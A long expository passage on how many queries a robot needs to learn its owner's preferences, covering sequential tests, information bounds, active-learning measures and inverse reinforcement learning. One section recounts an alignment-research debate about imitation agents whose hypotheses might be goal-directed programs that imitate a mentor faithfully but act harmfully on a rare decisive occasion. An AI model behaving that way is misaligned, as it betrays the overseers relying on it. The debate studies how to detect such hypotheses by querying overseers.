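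This saving depends on exact hypotheses. If the robot knows only that one of two cleans is better, but not by how much, it can't compute the score that Wald's test uses. For normally distributed data with unknown averages, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier prove that when δ is small, the best method that can stop early needs as many observations, to leading order, as the best method that fixes the number in advance.

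The time each answer takes the owner also matters. A careful answer that is right 90% of the time has a κ about 22 times that of a hasty answer that is right 60% of the time. A robot trying to distinguish two hypotheses should therefore prefer one careful answer to 20 hasty ones, but not to 25.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, apply this reasoning to a test that decides which of two values is the true share of, say, correct programs in a large collection. The test can use human labels, which are expensive but always right, and AI labels, which are cheap but may be wrong. They derive a lower bound on the total cost from KL divergence, and propose a version of Wald's test that also decides whether to ask the AI, a person, or the AI first and then a person. Its cost approaches the lower bound as the permitted error rates go to zero. In their simulations,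 it costs up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever is cheaper. The saving is largest when human labels are expensive, but not so expensive that the test should avoid them.

### When the answers barely differ

The lower bound is proportional to 1/κ, so it grows without limit as the two hypotheses' predictions approach each other. At κ = 0 it is infinite, because the robot's verdict has the same distribution under both hypotheses. For example, if the robot names the first hypothesis with probability 0.7 when the first is true, it also does so when the second is true, and is then wrong 70% of the time. No method can have an error rate below 50% under both hypotheses.

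Theorists therefore assume identifiability before they state a bound on the number of queries. Naghshvar and Javidi require that some query can separate each pair of hypotheses, though the query may differ from pair to pair. In version A, a question about the bedroom can separate two hypotheses that disagree only about the bedroom, but a question about newspapers can't.

Very large reward gaps, as with the owner who picks the better option 99.9% or 99.99% of the time, also make κ small. Suppose her comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and she prefers a thorough clean to a quick one. The difference in reward is twice as large under the second hypothesis as under the first. The table shows the least number of queries the robot needs if the first hypothesis is true and δ is 0.05.

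| Reward gap under the two hypotheses | How often she picks the thorough clean | κ | Least number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 52.5% and 55.0% | 0.0012 | about 2,100 |
| 1 and 2 | 73% and 88% | 0.083 | 32 |
| 2 and 4 | 88% and 98% | 0.13 | 20 |
| 5 and 10 | 99.3% and 99.995% | 0.027 | 99 |
| 8 and 16 | 99.97% and 99.99999% | 0.0023 | about 1,130 |

In the first row, the owner hardly cares which cleaning she gets, so her answers are mostly noise. In the last row, she almost never makes a mistake, but the robot learns nearly as little because both hypotheses predict the same answer almost every time. It would learn more from a closer choice, such as the gamble on a broken vase.

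Large gaps are a problem only when the hypotheses agree about which option is better. If one predicts the thorough clean 99.97% of the time and the other predicts the quick clean equally often, κ is about 8 and one comparison is enough. If the owner never errs, κ is infinite and the bound falls to zero. The minimum of one question then comes from the counting argument.

### Many hypotheses and Fano's inequality

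With more than two hypotheses and an owner who makes mistakes, the robot has to gather several bits from answers that each carry less than one. A yes/no answer that is right with probability p removes at most

I = 1 − H₂(p), where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

bits of entropy on average. This comes to 0.53 bits for an owner who is right 90% of the time and 0.029 bits for one who is right 60% of the time.

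The robot doesn't have to remove all the entropy if it may be wrong with probability δ. Fano's inequality limits how much can remain. Imagine somebody who knows the robot's verdict and wants to find out the true hypothesis. They first need to learn whether the verdict is right, which takes H₂(δ) bits. If it is wrong, they also need to learn which of the other N − 1 hypotheses is true, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits, but this happens only a fraction δ of the time. So at most H₂(δ) + δ log₂(N − 1) bits can remain. If all the hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the answers must have removed the rest of the initial log₂ N bits, and the average number of questions is at least

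(log₂ N − H₂(δ) − δ log₂(N − 1)) / I.

For version A with δ = 0.05, the numerator is 3 − 0.29 − 0.14 = 2.57 bits. The robot needs at least 4.8 questions on average if the owner is right 90% of the time, and 89 if she is right 60%. If the owner makes no mistakes and the robot is allowed no errors, the formula reduces to log₂ N.

Fano's inequality gives a weak bound when the robot must be very sure. However small δ is, the numerator never exceeds log₂ N, so for the owner who is right 60% of the time the bound never exceeds 103 questions. The two-hypothesis bound ignores N, so it is weak when N is large, but it grows with ln(1/δ). If the robot may be wrong only one time in a million, separating just two hypotheses takes at least 170 questions for the same owner.

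Naghshvar and Javidi prove a lower bound that contains both effects. Instead of fixing δ, they charge the robot L queries for a wrong verdict, so that a large L has the same effect as a small δ. Leaving out smaller terms, the least total cost is at least

log₂ N / I_max + log₂ L / D_max,

where I_max is the most entropy that one answer can remove on average, and D_max is the largest divergence, in bits, between any two hypotheses for any query. The first term is the cost of finding a promising hypothesis among the N, and the second is the cost of making sure that it is right.

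### Dividing questions among rivals

D_max is optimistic, because a query that separates the truth from one rival may not separate it from another. Suppose the owner in version A allows all three things. The nearest rivals are the three hypotheses that get a single answer wrong, and each question separates the truth from only one of them. If the robot asks too many questions about the newspapers, it will stay unsure about the bedroom.

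To find the best division, let w_a be the share of the robot's questions that are of kind a, and let κ_a(j) be the divergence between the truth and rival j for a question of that kind. The robot then separates the truth from rival j at an average rate of Σ w_a κ_a(j) per question. It has to rule out every rival, so the slowest of these rates sets the total, and the best it can do is to choose the shares that make the slowest rate as high as possible:

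E[τ] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) / D, where D = max over w of min over j of Σ w_a κ_a(j).

The proof applies the two-hypothesis argument to each rival. Each rival gives an inequality, and under any method the robot's average numbers of questions must satisfy all of these inequalities at once.

If the owner is right 60% of the time about everything, the robot does best in version A by asking a third of its questions on each subject. The slowest rate is then 0.081/3 = 0.027, and the robot needs at least 98 questions at δ = 0.05, a little more than the 89 from Fano's inequality. A simple method, which asks about each subject until one answer leads by ten, needs about 145 questions and is wrong about 5% of the time.

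The shares change if she is less reliable about some subjects than others. Suppose she is right 90% of the time about the newspapers and the desk, but only 60% of the time about the bedroom. The minimum falls to 36 questions, and 92% of them should be about the bedroom. The robot needs the most answers there to be sure, because her answers about the bedroom are the least reliable.

A robot that wants only a good policy has fewer rival hypotheses to rule out, since it can ignore any under which the same policy is best. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which the agent has K options and wants to find the one with the highest average reward. The rivals are all the problems in which some other option is best. There are infinitely many, because the agent doesn't know the averages, but the same inequality holds for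 any δ.

In one example, three options succeed 50%, 10% and 2% of the time. The best split of trials among them is about 39%, 42% and 19%, so an agent should try the second-best option slightly more often than the best one. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 32 trials.

These shares depend on the averages the agent is trying to learn. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the averages as it goes, computes the best shares for those estimates and adjusts its trials towards those shares. It also tries every option now and then, in case early bad luck has made a good option look poor. Its average number of trials approaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) extends the lower bound to agents that must pick a set of options instead of one. The proof is nearly the same, except that the rivals are now the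 problems in which a different set is best.

### Chernoff's design and the cost of searching

This way of dividing observations goes back to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Wald's tester had to take observations as they came, but in 1959 Chernoff let the tester choose which experiment to run next. His rule finds the hypothesis that currently looks most likely, then picks the next query at random, using the probabilities that would best separate that hypothesis from its rivals if it were true. The leading hypothesis may be wrong at first, but as answers come in it will usually be the true one, and the robot then asks questions in the right proportions.

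For a fixed list of hypotheses, the ratio of the cost of Chernoff's rule to the lowest possible cost approaches 1 as the penalty for errors grows. His proof covers only this limit. *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) adds an upper bound for the rule that holds at any fixed δ. Chernoff also assumed that every query separates every pair of hypotheses, which isn't true in version A. Naghshvar and Javidi remove this assumption by adding an earlier phase in which the robot uses a mixture of queries that separates all the pairs.

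A more serious weakness of the rule is that it finds the right hypothesis slowly when N is large. In version B, the owner wants to keep exactly one object on the shelf. Suppose she can answer both "Is it the concert ticket?" and "Is it one of these four?" with 90% reliability. If the ticket is the favourite, the first question separates it from all seven rivals, while the second separates it from only the four objects in the other half. Chernoff's rule therefore always asks about the favourite by itself. This is the best way to confirm a hypothesis that is probably right, but with a million equally likely objects, asking about one of them removes only about 0.0000025 bits of entropy on average, compared with 0.53 for asking about half of them.

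*Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016) reports this problem in a search for rare events among many data streams, where the number of observations Chernoff's test needs grows in proportion to the number of streams. The max–min problem that determines the shares can also be hard to solve with many hypotheses or many possible queries.

Naghshvar and Javidi propose a policy in which the robot chooses queries that are informative whichever hypothesis is true, until the probability of some hypothesis passes a threshold above one half. It then chooses queries that test the most probable hypothesis. Under a technical condition, the number of queries this policy needs grows at the same rate as the lower bound in both log N and log L. For a noisy search in which a question about many objects is as reliable as a question about one, they show that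 the policy matches the lower bound when N and L are both large. If the owner can judge only one object at a time, the robot can't search this way and needs far more than log₂ N queries.

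## Hypotheses that differ only in rare cases

In version B of the cleaning problem, the owner wants to keep exactly one of eight objects on a shelf. Suppose she can judge only one object at a time and never makes a mistake. The robot asks whether it may throw away the jam jar. If she says no, the jar is the object she wants to keep, and the robot can stop asking. If she says yes, the robot has ruled out only one of its eight hypotheses.

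In the worst case she says yes six times in a row. Two objects then remain, and the robot needs a seventh question to learn which of them she wants to keep. Changing the order of the questions doesn't avoid this, because each yes rules out only one hypothesis. With N objects the robot needs up to N − 1 questions, far more than the log₂ N that are enough when each question splits the hypotheses evenly. If every object is equally likely to be the one she wants to keep, the average is (N − 1)(N + 2)/(2N), or 4.4 questions for eight objects and about 500,000 for a million.

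Accepting a few errors barely reduces the number of questions the robot may need to ask. After q questions, the robot has either found the object or must guess among the N − q that are left, so its chance of being right is (q + 1)/N. To be right 95% of the time with a million objects, it may have to ask up to 949,999 questions.

Similar problems can require very different numbers of questions. Suppose a robot wants to know at which hours it may vacuum. If its owner wants quiet from some hour until midnight, there are 25 possibilities, and the robot can find the right one in five questions by repeatedly halving them. If she instead wants quiet only while she naps, for one unknown hour out of the 24, it may need 23 questions. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, trace this contrast to Sanjoy Dasgupta, who found in 2005 that for some sets of hypotheses, such as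 intervals on a line, choosing the questions is hardly better in the worst case than asking about random examples. Most of the sets that interest learning theorists seem to share this limitation.

### Measuring how hard a set of hypotheses is

The teaching dimension is one of several measures in active learning of how many questions a set of hypotheses requires. It is the number of answered questions that a teacher who knows the true hypothesis must show the robot when that hypothesis is the hardest one to teach. In version A it is 3, because the newspapers, the desk and the bedroom each need an answer. In version B it is 1, because the teacher can point to the concert ticket and say "keep this". A robot without a teacher has to find the ticket first, so it can need far more questions than the teaching dimension.

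The extended teaching dimension corrects this by also considering lists of answers that no hypothesis predicts. It is the number of answers somebody must check, on the worst complete list, before at most one hypothesis still fits. In version B, the worst list is the one where the owner would throw away all eight objects, and it takes seven of those answers to get down to one hypothesis. In version A, the number is 3 for every list.

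In the worst case the robot needs at least this many questions, since the owner's answers may follow the worst list until only one hypothesis is left. It never needs more than log₂ N times as many. For every question, the robot notes the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses predict. It then asks a small set of questions that would leave at most one hypothesis if every answer matched the majority prediction. If they all match, it has finished. If an answer doesn't match, it rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, which can happen at most log₂ N times.

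A third measure, the disagreement coefficient, suits a robot that only needs to predict most of the owner's answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for reward learning from comparisons. The distance between two hypotheses is the share of questions on which they predict different answers. For each distance ρ, we can find the share of questions on which any hypotheses within ρ of the truth disagree, and divide that share by ρ. The coefficient, ζ, is the largest value of this ratio over all ρ.

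Suppose all questions are equally common. In version A, each of the three nearest rivals is at a distance of 1/3 from the truth, and at least one of them is wrong on every question, so ζ is 1/(1/3) = 3. In version B, any two hypotheses differ on two of the eight objects, so every rival is at a distance of 1/4. At least one rival is wrong about each object, so ζ is 1/(1/4) = 4. A large coefficient means that many hypotheses are nearly right but each is wrong about something different, so no question tests many of them at once.

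Hanneke and Yang show that most such measures have the same worst-case value, which they call the star number. It is the largest number of questions that can be chosen so that some hypothesis has, for each question, a rival that differs from it on that question and agrees with it on the rest. In version B, the ticket hypothesis has such a rival for each of the other seven objects, so the star number is 7. The disagreement coefficient also rises to 7 if the questions are spread evenly over those seven objects alone.

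The next table includes larger versions of both problems, with ten independent yes/no questions in version A and 1,024 objects in version B.

| | A, 8 hypotheses | B, 8 hypotheses | A, 1,024 hypotheses | B, 1,024 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching dimension | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Extended teaching dimension | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Disagreement coefficient, all questions equally common | 3 | 4 | 10 | 512 |
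| Star number | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Questions needed in the worst case | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1,023 |

Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound in which the coefficient appears directly. Their algorithm asks only about comparisons on which the remaining reward hypotheses disagree. If the owner makes no mistakes, then with probability at least 1 − δ it finds a hypothesis that mispredicts at most a share ε of her comparisons, after a number of queries of order

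ζ (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) log(1/ε).

Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which the hypotheses give every possible combination of answers (3 in version A, 1 in version B). The proof divides the queries into batches. Each batch is large enough that the surviving hypotheses lie within a certain distance of the correct one, namely 1/(2ζ) times the share of comparisons on which the hypotheses disagreed before the batch. By the definition of ζ, the survivors then disagree on at most half as many comparisons as before, so about log₂(1/ε) batches are enough.

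Hanneke and Yang study a noise model in which some answers may be close to coin tosses, with a limit on how common such questions are. When the noise is high, all sets of hypotheses with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case. The number also depends on the star number when the noise is low.

These last results concern a robot that may mispredict a small share of answers, a standard that is easy to meet in version B. With a million objects, even a wrong hypothesis predicts 999,998 of the owner's answers correctly, so a robot that needs only 99% accuracy can pick a hypothesis at random without asking any questions. It has to find the ticket only if throwing it away would be a serious loss.

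### One lone prediction per decision

In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen describes an agent for which such losses matter. The agent, which comes from the paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), imitates an overseer called the mentor. Its hypotheses are about what the mentor would do, and it asks the mentor for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. Lowering one of its parameters makes it more cautious, so it resembles the mentor more closely but keeps asking for longer. Cohen worries that a hypothesis might be a program with its own goals that predicts the mentor well in general but wrongly on an occasion that matters.

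In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how the number of queries depends on the number of hypotheses, and gave an example. Suppose the robot also looks after the owner's father and must decide on N occasions whether to give him a tablet. Giving or withholding it at the wrong time could kill him, so the robot can't stay safe by always withholding it. The robot has N hypotheses about what the owner would do, and one of them is true. On one occasion, all N − 1 false hypotheses predict the same fatal action, and only the true one predicts the right action. On each of the other N − 1 occasions, a different false hypothesis predicts the wrong action, and the rest predict the right one.

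The robot doesn't know which occasion is decisive. Each time, it sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others, so it can't safely follow either the majority or the exception. It has to ask the owner, and each answer on an ordinary occasion rules out only the hypothesis that stood alone. This is version B, except that the robot can't choose the order of the questions. It needs up to N − 1 queries, and about N/2 on average if the decisive occasion is equally likely to be any of them. With 1,000 occasions, that is up to 999 queries and about 500 on average. The robot can ask less often if it accepts some risk. For example, if it accepts a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, it can plan to follow the majority on 10 of the 1,000 occasions without asking.

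If all N hypotheses have the same prior, the true one has prior p = 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/p. Theorists usually hope for growth in proportion to log(1/p). Christiano thought that the prior of a correct hypothesis about a human being is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make 1/p queries infeasible.

Cohen accepted the conclusion, though he noted that some hypotheses will have dropped out before the last occasion. He wrote that the dependence on p is "certainly no better than that" and that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the example was unrealistic for the early stages of learning, because most hypotheses with a higher prior than the true one would fail immediately, for instance by mispredicting the paragraph he was writing. As long as each observation eliminates at least half of them, the number of queries grows only logarithmically. Christiano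 replied that the bound Cohen had proved is less helpful if the method relies mainly on this early phase, and that the argument about this phase would be worth formalising too. If any hypotheses are wrong only in rare cases, the halving must also stop eventually, and the robot then has to eliminate the remaining hypotheses one at a time.

### Asking only when the vote is close

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy answered Christiano with an algorithm whose query count depends on the total prior probability of the harmful hypotheses. Let m be an upper bound on that total, and let p be a lower bound on the prior of the true hypothesis. The agent starts by discarding every hypothesis with a prior below p. Each round has two possible actions, and the agent adds up the priors of the surviving hypotheses that predict each one. If one total exceeds the other by more than m, or if all the surviving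 hypotheses agree, the agent takes the favoured action; otherwise, it asks its overseers.

Suppose m is 0.01 and the totals are 0.30 for giving the tablet and 0.25 for withholding it. The robot gives the tablet without asking, because the harmful hypotheses can't have changed the result. Even if all of them counted toward giving it, removing them would leave at least 0.29 against 0.25. If the totals were 0.280 and 0.275, removing them could leave 0.270 against 0.275, so the robot would ask.

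To count the queries, let W be the total prior of the hypotheses that survive so far. When the agent asks because the vote is close, the smaller side holds at least (W − m)/2, so whichever answer comes back, at most (W + m)/2 survives. The excess of W over m therefore at least halves with every such query, and W approaches m after roughly log₂(1/m) queries. From then on the agent may have to ask whenever a single hypothesis disagrees with the rest. But each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a prior of at least p, which can happen at most about m/p times. The total is roughly

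log₂(1/m) + m/p.

For m = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, the first term is about 7 and the second is 10,000, so the robot needs about 10,000 queries, compared with the million that 1/p would give. In Christiano's example, all the false hypotheses are harmful, so m is (N − 1)/N, p is 1/N, and m/p is N − 1. Kosoy's algorithm does no better there than asking on every occasion until the decisive one. The algorithm helps when harmful hypotheses are a small part of the prior.

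Kosoy lists several assumptions that the argument depends on. There are only two actions, every hypothesis predicts a definite action, and the agent acts on the weighted vote instead of picking a hypothesis at random. Somebody must know values for m and p, and she concedes that finding them isn't easy. A vote without the harmful hypotheses must always lead to a safe action, although the remaining hypotheses can be mistaken too. Kosoy would like a formal justification for this assumption. Asking must also never make things unsafe, an assumption that fails if the father needs his tablet now and the owner is asleep.

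Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for a human whose actions are predictable. For a human who acts partly at random, he conjectured that the number grows as (m/p)², because a harmful hypothesis could then get the probabilities slightly wrong instead of predicting a wrong action outright. That would be 100 million queries in the example above, but nobody in the discussion proved the conjecture. One participant warned that extending the result to random answers may not be straightforward, since an agent can ask with a probability that falls to zero and still ask infinitely often. For example, if it asks with probability 1/t in round t, it asks only about 14 times in the first million rounds, but the expected total grows without limit.

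The participants disagreed about whether m/p is small. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under the prior they had in mind, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra bit it takes to write down. If some harmful hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, m/p is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Christiano didn't think a 100-bit difference would be surprising between hypotheses a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be shorter, because a harmful program must both predict what the mentor would do and decide when to do something else, and the part that makes the prediction should be shorter than the whole. Christiano objected that a part isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and run it.

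Kosoy conceded that harmful hypotheses could have such an advantage and suggested a different prior that would remove it. She also argued that a large m/p would imply that humanity had worse problems than AI, but later marked this argument as wrong. Since nobody knows how to measure m or p, designers can't yet use the formula to work out how many queries to allow. It does show that adding harmless hypotheses adds few queries, as long as they don't lower p.

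Christiano also objected to the algorithm's computing time. The algorithm has to keep track of all the surviving hypotheses, while an efficient learner, such as a neural network, probably runs one hypothesis most of the time. He estimated that the algorithm could multiply the computing time for each decision by m/p. Kosoy thought an efficient algorithm could probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once.

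### Waiting for the rare case

Rare differences also slow learning when the robot can ask only stream queries, which are questions about situations that actually arise. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the windows shut when a guest with a pollen allergy visits, and such a guest comes on one day in a thousand. The two hypotheses predict the same answers on all other days.

Let α be the share of situations in which two hypotheses differ, and let each new situation be an independent draw. If κ is the information per query in those situations, a robot that asks about everything gains at most ακ per situation on average, because the rest contribute nothing. The lower bound for two hypotheses then applies with ακ in place of κ:

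average number of situations ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) / (ακ).

So the wait is 1/α times as long. With δ = 0.05 and an owner who is right 90% of the time, the robot needs at least 1.5 useful answers on average, which take about 1,500 days to collect. If she is right 60% of the time, it needs 33, which take about 90 years. If the robot recognises the days that matter and asks only then, the number of questions stays at 1.5 or 33. Otherwise it has to ask every day, and the owner answers 1/α times as many questions.

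Even with a perfectly reliable owner, the robot has to wait for an allergic guest. Suppose it must decide after a fixed number of days T. The chance that no allergic guest has come by then is (1 − α)^T. If none has, the robot can only guess, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of the hypotheses. For an error rate of δ = 5%, T must be about ln(1/(2δ))/α, or 2,300 days. Laidlaw and Russell's lower bound for the emergency room doctor has the same form, with the chance of a borderline patient in place of α.

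The robot can avoid the wait with a constructed query, in which it describes an invented visit of this kind to the owner and asks what she would want. If it can't do that, a long wait may still do no harm, provided the robot notices the allergic guest and asks before it touches the windows. But the wait is a problem for anyone who wants to be sure of the robot's behaviour in advance, because years of correct behaviour are almost equally likely under both hypotheses.

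### One extra question can change the count

The star number and similar measures work well for yes/no questions, but *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that no measure of the usual kind predicts the query count of every set of reward functions. The agent in this setting knows the set of possible reward functions and looks for the best option by trying one option per query and observing its reward. Whenever one of the measures the paper considers is large, a finite set of options, together with the rewards that the possible reward functions give them, is enough to prove that the measure is large.

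The proof adds one option to a hard problem. Take a set of reward functions for which the measure is large, and pick an option outside the finite set that proves it. Then change every reward function so that the reward of this option encodes which option is best. The finite set still proves that the measure is large, but the agent now needs at most two queries. In version B, this amounts to letting the robot ask "Which object do you want to keep?" One answer then settles the matter, although the star number is still 7, because the seven objects and the rival hypotheses are still there. (The extended teaching dimension does fall to 1. It takes account of every available question, so a finite set of them can't prove that it is large, and the theorem doesn't cover it.)

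A small query count doesn't guarantee that the agent can work out which queries to make. Brukhim and colleagues construct a set of reward functions in which the reward of one option encodes a logical formula. The reward of the option that corresponds to the formula's first solution, if it has any, encodes the location of the best option. Two queries are enough, but between them the agent must find values for the variables that make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast method for doing this. No algorithm can find the best option in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Other standard tasks remain easy for the same set, including fitting a reward function to data and finding the best option for a known reward function.

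Noise can make a clue much less useful. In another of their examples, the best option is number i on an endless list, and trying option 0 gives a reward of 1/(2i). One exact observation of that reward reveals i. But the reward is 0.0005 for i = 1,000 and 0.0004995 for i = 1,001, and the differences keep shrinking further down the list. With any amount of normally distributed noise, no fixed number of queries is enough for every i.

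If the list has only K options, the clue can still save some queries. When the clue is i/(4K) and the noise is substantial, the agent's best strategy is to measure the clue roughly and then test the remaining candidates. Measuring it to within r takes on the order of 1/r² queries and leaves about rK candidates. The total number of queries is smallest when r is about K^(−1/3), where it is of order K^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a million options, that is on the order of 10,000 queries, compared with a million for testing them all. If there is no noise, or the noise is small enough, one query is sufficient.

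Brukhim and colleagues also show that an agent that makes as few queries as possible may have to accept high regret. In their example, the options that reveal the best choice are poor choices themselves. For any number d, they construct a problem that takes between d and 80d queries to solve. Every algorithm that finds the best option within T queries with probability at least 3/4 has regret of at least d/128 under some hypothesis. An algorithm that aims for low regret instead, and doesn't have to find the best option within T queries, has regret of at most 8√(2T log T). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this second bound is smaller than the first whenever T is well below d².

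## When the agent chooses the tasks and when the world does

In most of the examples so far, the owner answered yes or no, or picked one of two options. She can also answer with a demonstration. Amin and colleagues ask how many demonstrations a robot needs if it works for the same person on one task after another. They call this repeated inverse reinforcement learning, "inverse" because the robot infers the reward from behaviour.

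As before, the owner acts optimally for θ + R, where θ is her hidden reward and R is the known reward of the task, such as points for a clean kitchen floor. Each demonstration shows how much time her policy spends in each state. The values of θ lie between −1 and 1 and stay the same in every task. Adding a constant to θ does not change which policies are optimal, so the robot can set the reward of one reference state, say the hall, to 0. This leaves d other states.

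### Tasks that the robot designs

Suppose first that the robot can design any task it likes, so its queries are constructed queries. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the owner starts in a random state other than the hall and can either stay there for good or move to the hall for good. If she spends no time in the kitchen, she must find the hall at least as good, so θ + R is at most 0 in the kitchen. If she does spend time there, θ + R is at least 0.

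In the first task the robot sets R to 0 everywhere. If she stays in the kitchen but leaves the bedroom, her reward θ lies between 0 and 1 in the kitchen and between −1 and 0 in the bedroom. In the second task the robot sets R to −0.5 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the bedroom, to test whether θ is above 0.5 in the kitchen and above −0.5 in the bedroom. Each task halves the range for every state, so after k tasks the middle of each range is within 2^(−k) of the truth. Seven tasks are enough for an accuracy of ε = 0.01, and in general the robot needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations.

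The number of states doesn't appear in this formula because the owner answers one yes/no question about every state in each demonstration. The counting bound allows this. With a two-way choice in each of d states, she can give 2^d different demonstrations, so each can carry d bits, and finding d rewards to within ε takes about d log₂(1/ε) bits. But she still has to make every choice, and seven demonstrations contain 70 choices if there are ten states and 7,000 if there are a thousand. So the robot saves her time only if showing a whole policy takes her much less effort than making the choices one by one.

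Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that the robot doesn't need task rewards if it can design the environments. The number of demonstrations it needs then also grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The robot can't learn the scale of θ this way, or rule out that the owner is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent owner might do anything.

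An experimenter who can't build arbitrary environments may still have several to choose from, like a psychologist with a few mazes for a mouse. Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative environment at each step is then near optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### Tasks that the world sets

A household robot usually can't choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, the world chooses each task, and the proof covers even the least helpful choices. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If it loses at most ε compared with the owner's best policy, she accepts it. Otherwise she counts a mistake and demonstrates what she wanted.

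The robot can no longer be sure of identifying θ, because the world may never present a task that involves the bedroom. In that case the robot doesn't need to know about the bedroom, so Amin and colleagues instead bound the number of mistakes it makes.

They represent each policy as a list x of the shares of time it spends in the d states. The policy's value is then (θ + R) · x, the average reward weighted by these shares. The robot maintains an ellipsoid, a higher-dimensional oval, that contains every θ not yet ruled out, and acts as if its centre c were the true θ.

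Suppose the robot makes a mistake with policy x, and the owner demonstrates x*. She loses more than ε by her own standard if the robot follows x, so (θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε. The robot chose x because it looked best under c, so (c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward:

(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

So the true reward lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards everything on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

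For example, let the centre be 0 for both the kitchen and the bedroom, and let the task pay 0.2 for time in the bedroom. The robot proposes to spend all its time there, and the owner shows it staying in the kitchen. The robot concludes that she values the kitchen more than the bedroom. (Her choice actually shows that the gap is more than 0.2, but the algorithm doesn't use this.)

Each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because no cut removes a reward that is within ε/2 of the truth in every state. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and the last is at least as large as a ball of radius ε/4. The logarithm of the volume can therefore fall by at most d ln(4√d/ε), so the number of mistakes is at most

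2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,570 mistakes, each followed by a demonstration. Tightening the accuracy to ε = 0.001 raises the bound only to about 2,080, while doubling the number of states to d = 20, with ε still at 0.01, raises it to about 6,290. If the reward depends on a few features of each state, such as noise and dirt, d is the number of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) uses the same argument for rewards that change with a context set by the world, and also gets a polynomial bound on the number of mistakes.

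### How many mistakes no method can avoid

Amin and colleagues also prove that every method makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. For example, a robot might have ten possible chores, each with a hidden value to its owner drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. On each of the first ten days, it must decide whether to do a new chore that carries no task reward. It knows nothing about how the owner values that chore, so it is wrong half the time.

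Afterwards the robot knows whether she likes each chore. For the next ten days, the world subtracts 0.5 from the value of each chore she likes and adds 0.5 to the value of each one she dislikes. Each total is now between −0.5 and 0.5 and again equally likely to be positive or negative, so the robot has to guess again. The world continues until the amounts at stake are too small for a wrong guess to count as a mistake. This is the same binary search the robot would run itself, except that it covers one state at a time and the robot must act before it learns the answer.

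For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, a rough count gives five mistakes in each of 6.6 phases, or 33 in total. The full proof allows for losses below ε, which don't count as mistakes, and guarantees an average of 12.5 mistakes. The construction also works in a Markov decision process with only two actions.

Much of the gap between a few dozen and 1,570 comes from the ellipsoid. Each cut removes half of it, but the new ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half takes in so much discarded space that the guaranteed reduction in volume for d = 10 is only 4.4%. If the robot instead keeps the exact set of remaining rewards and acts on its centre of gravity, the same argument gives at most about 130 mistakes, because any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at most 63% of its volume. This bound grows as d log(1/ε), the same rate as the lower bound. The exact centre of gravity is very hard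 to compute when d is large, but the robot can estimate it by sampling.

None of these figures includes the time the owner spends checking proposals, and she has to judge every policy, including the good ones. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because she only has to say whether the loss exceeds ε, and because a loss she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second reason is weaker if the robot causes damage that she discovers later. They also prove that if no possible task could lead to another mistake, the robot's estimate is within ε of θ in every state, and she can stop checking. But a robot that takes tasks as they come can't bring this about, and the owner can't tell when it has happened.

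### Total loss instead of mistakes

In a count of mistakes, a loss of 0.02 counts the same as a loss of 1. A related line of work instead adds up the losses to get the regret. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the setting with a hospital resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician picks. The physician weighs d attributes of each treatment but never explains the weights. The weights and each treatment's attributes are vectors of length at most 1.

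Earlier bounds on the resident's regret grew with the number of patients T, at first as √T. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to d log T. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, September 2026) proved a bound of order √d that holds for any number of patients, but its constant was about two million and the algorithm was not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Gupta and colleagues now have an efficient algorithm whose regret is below 13√d.

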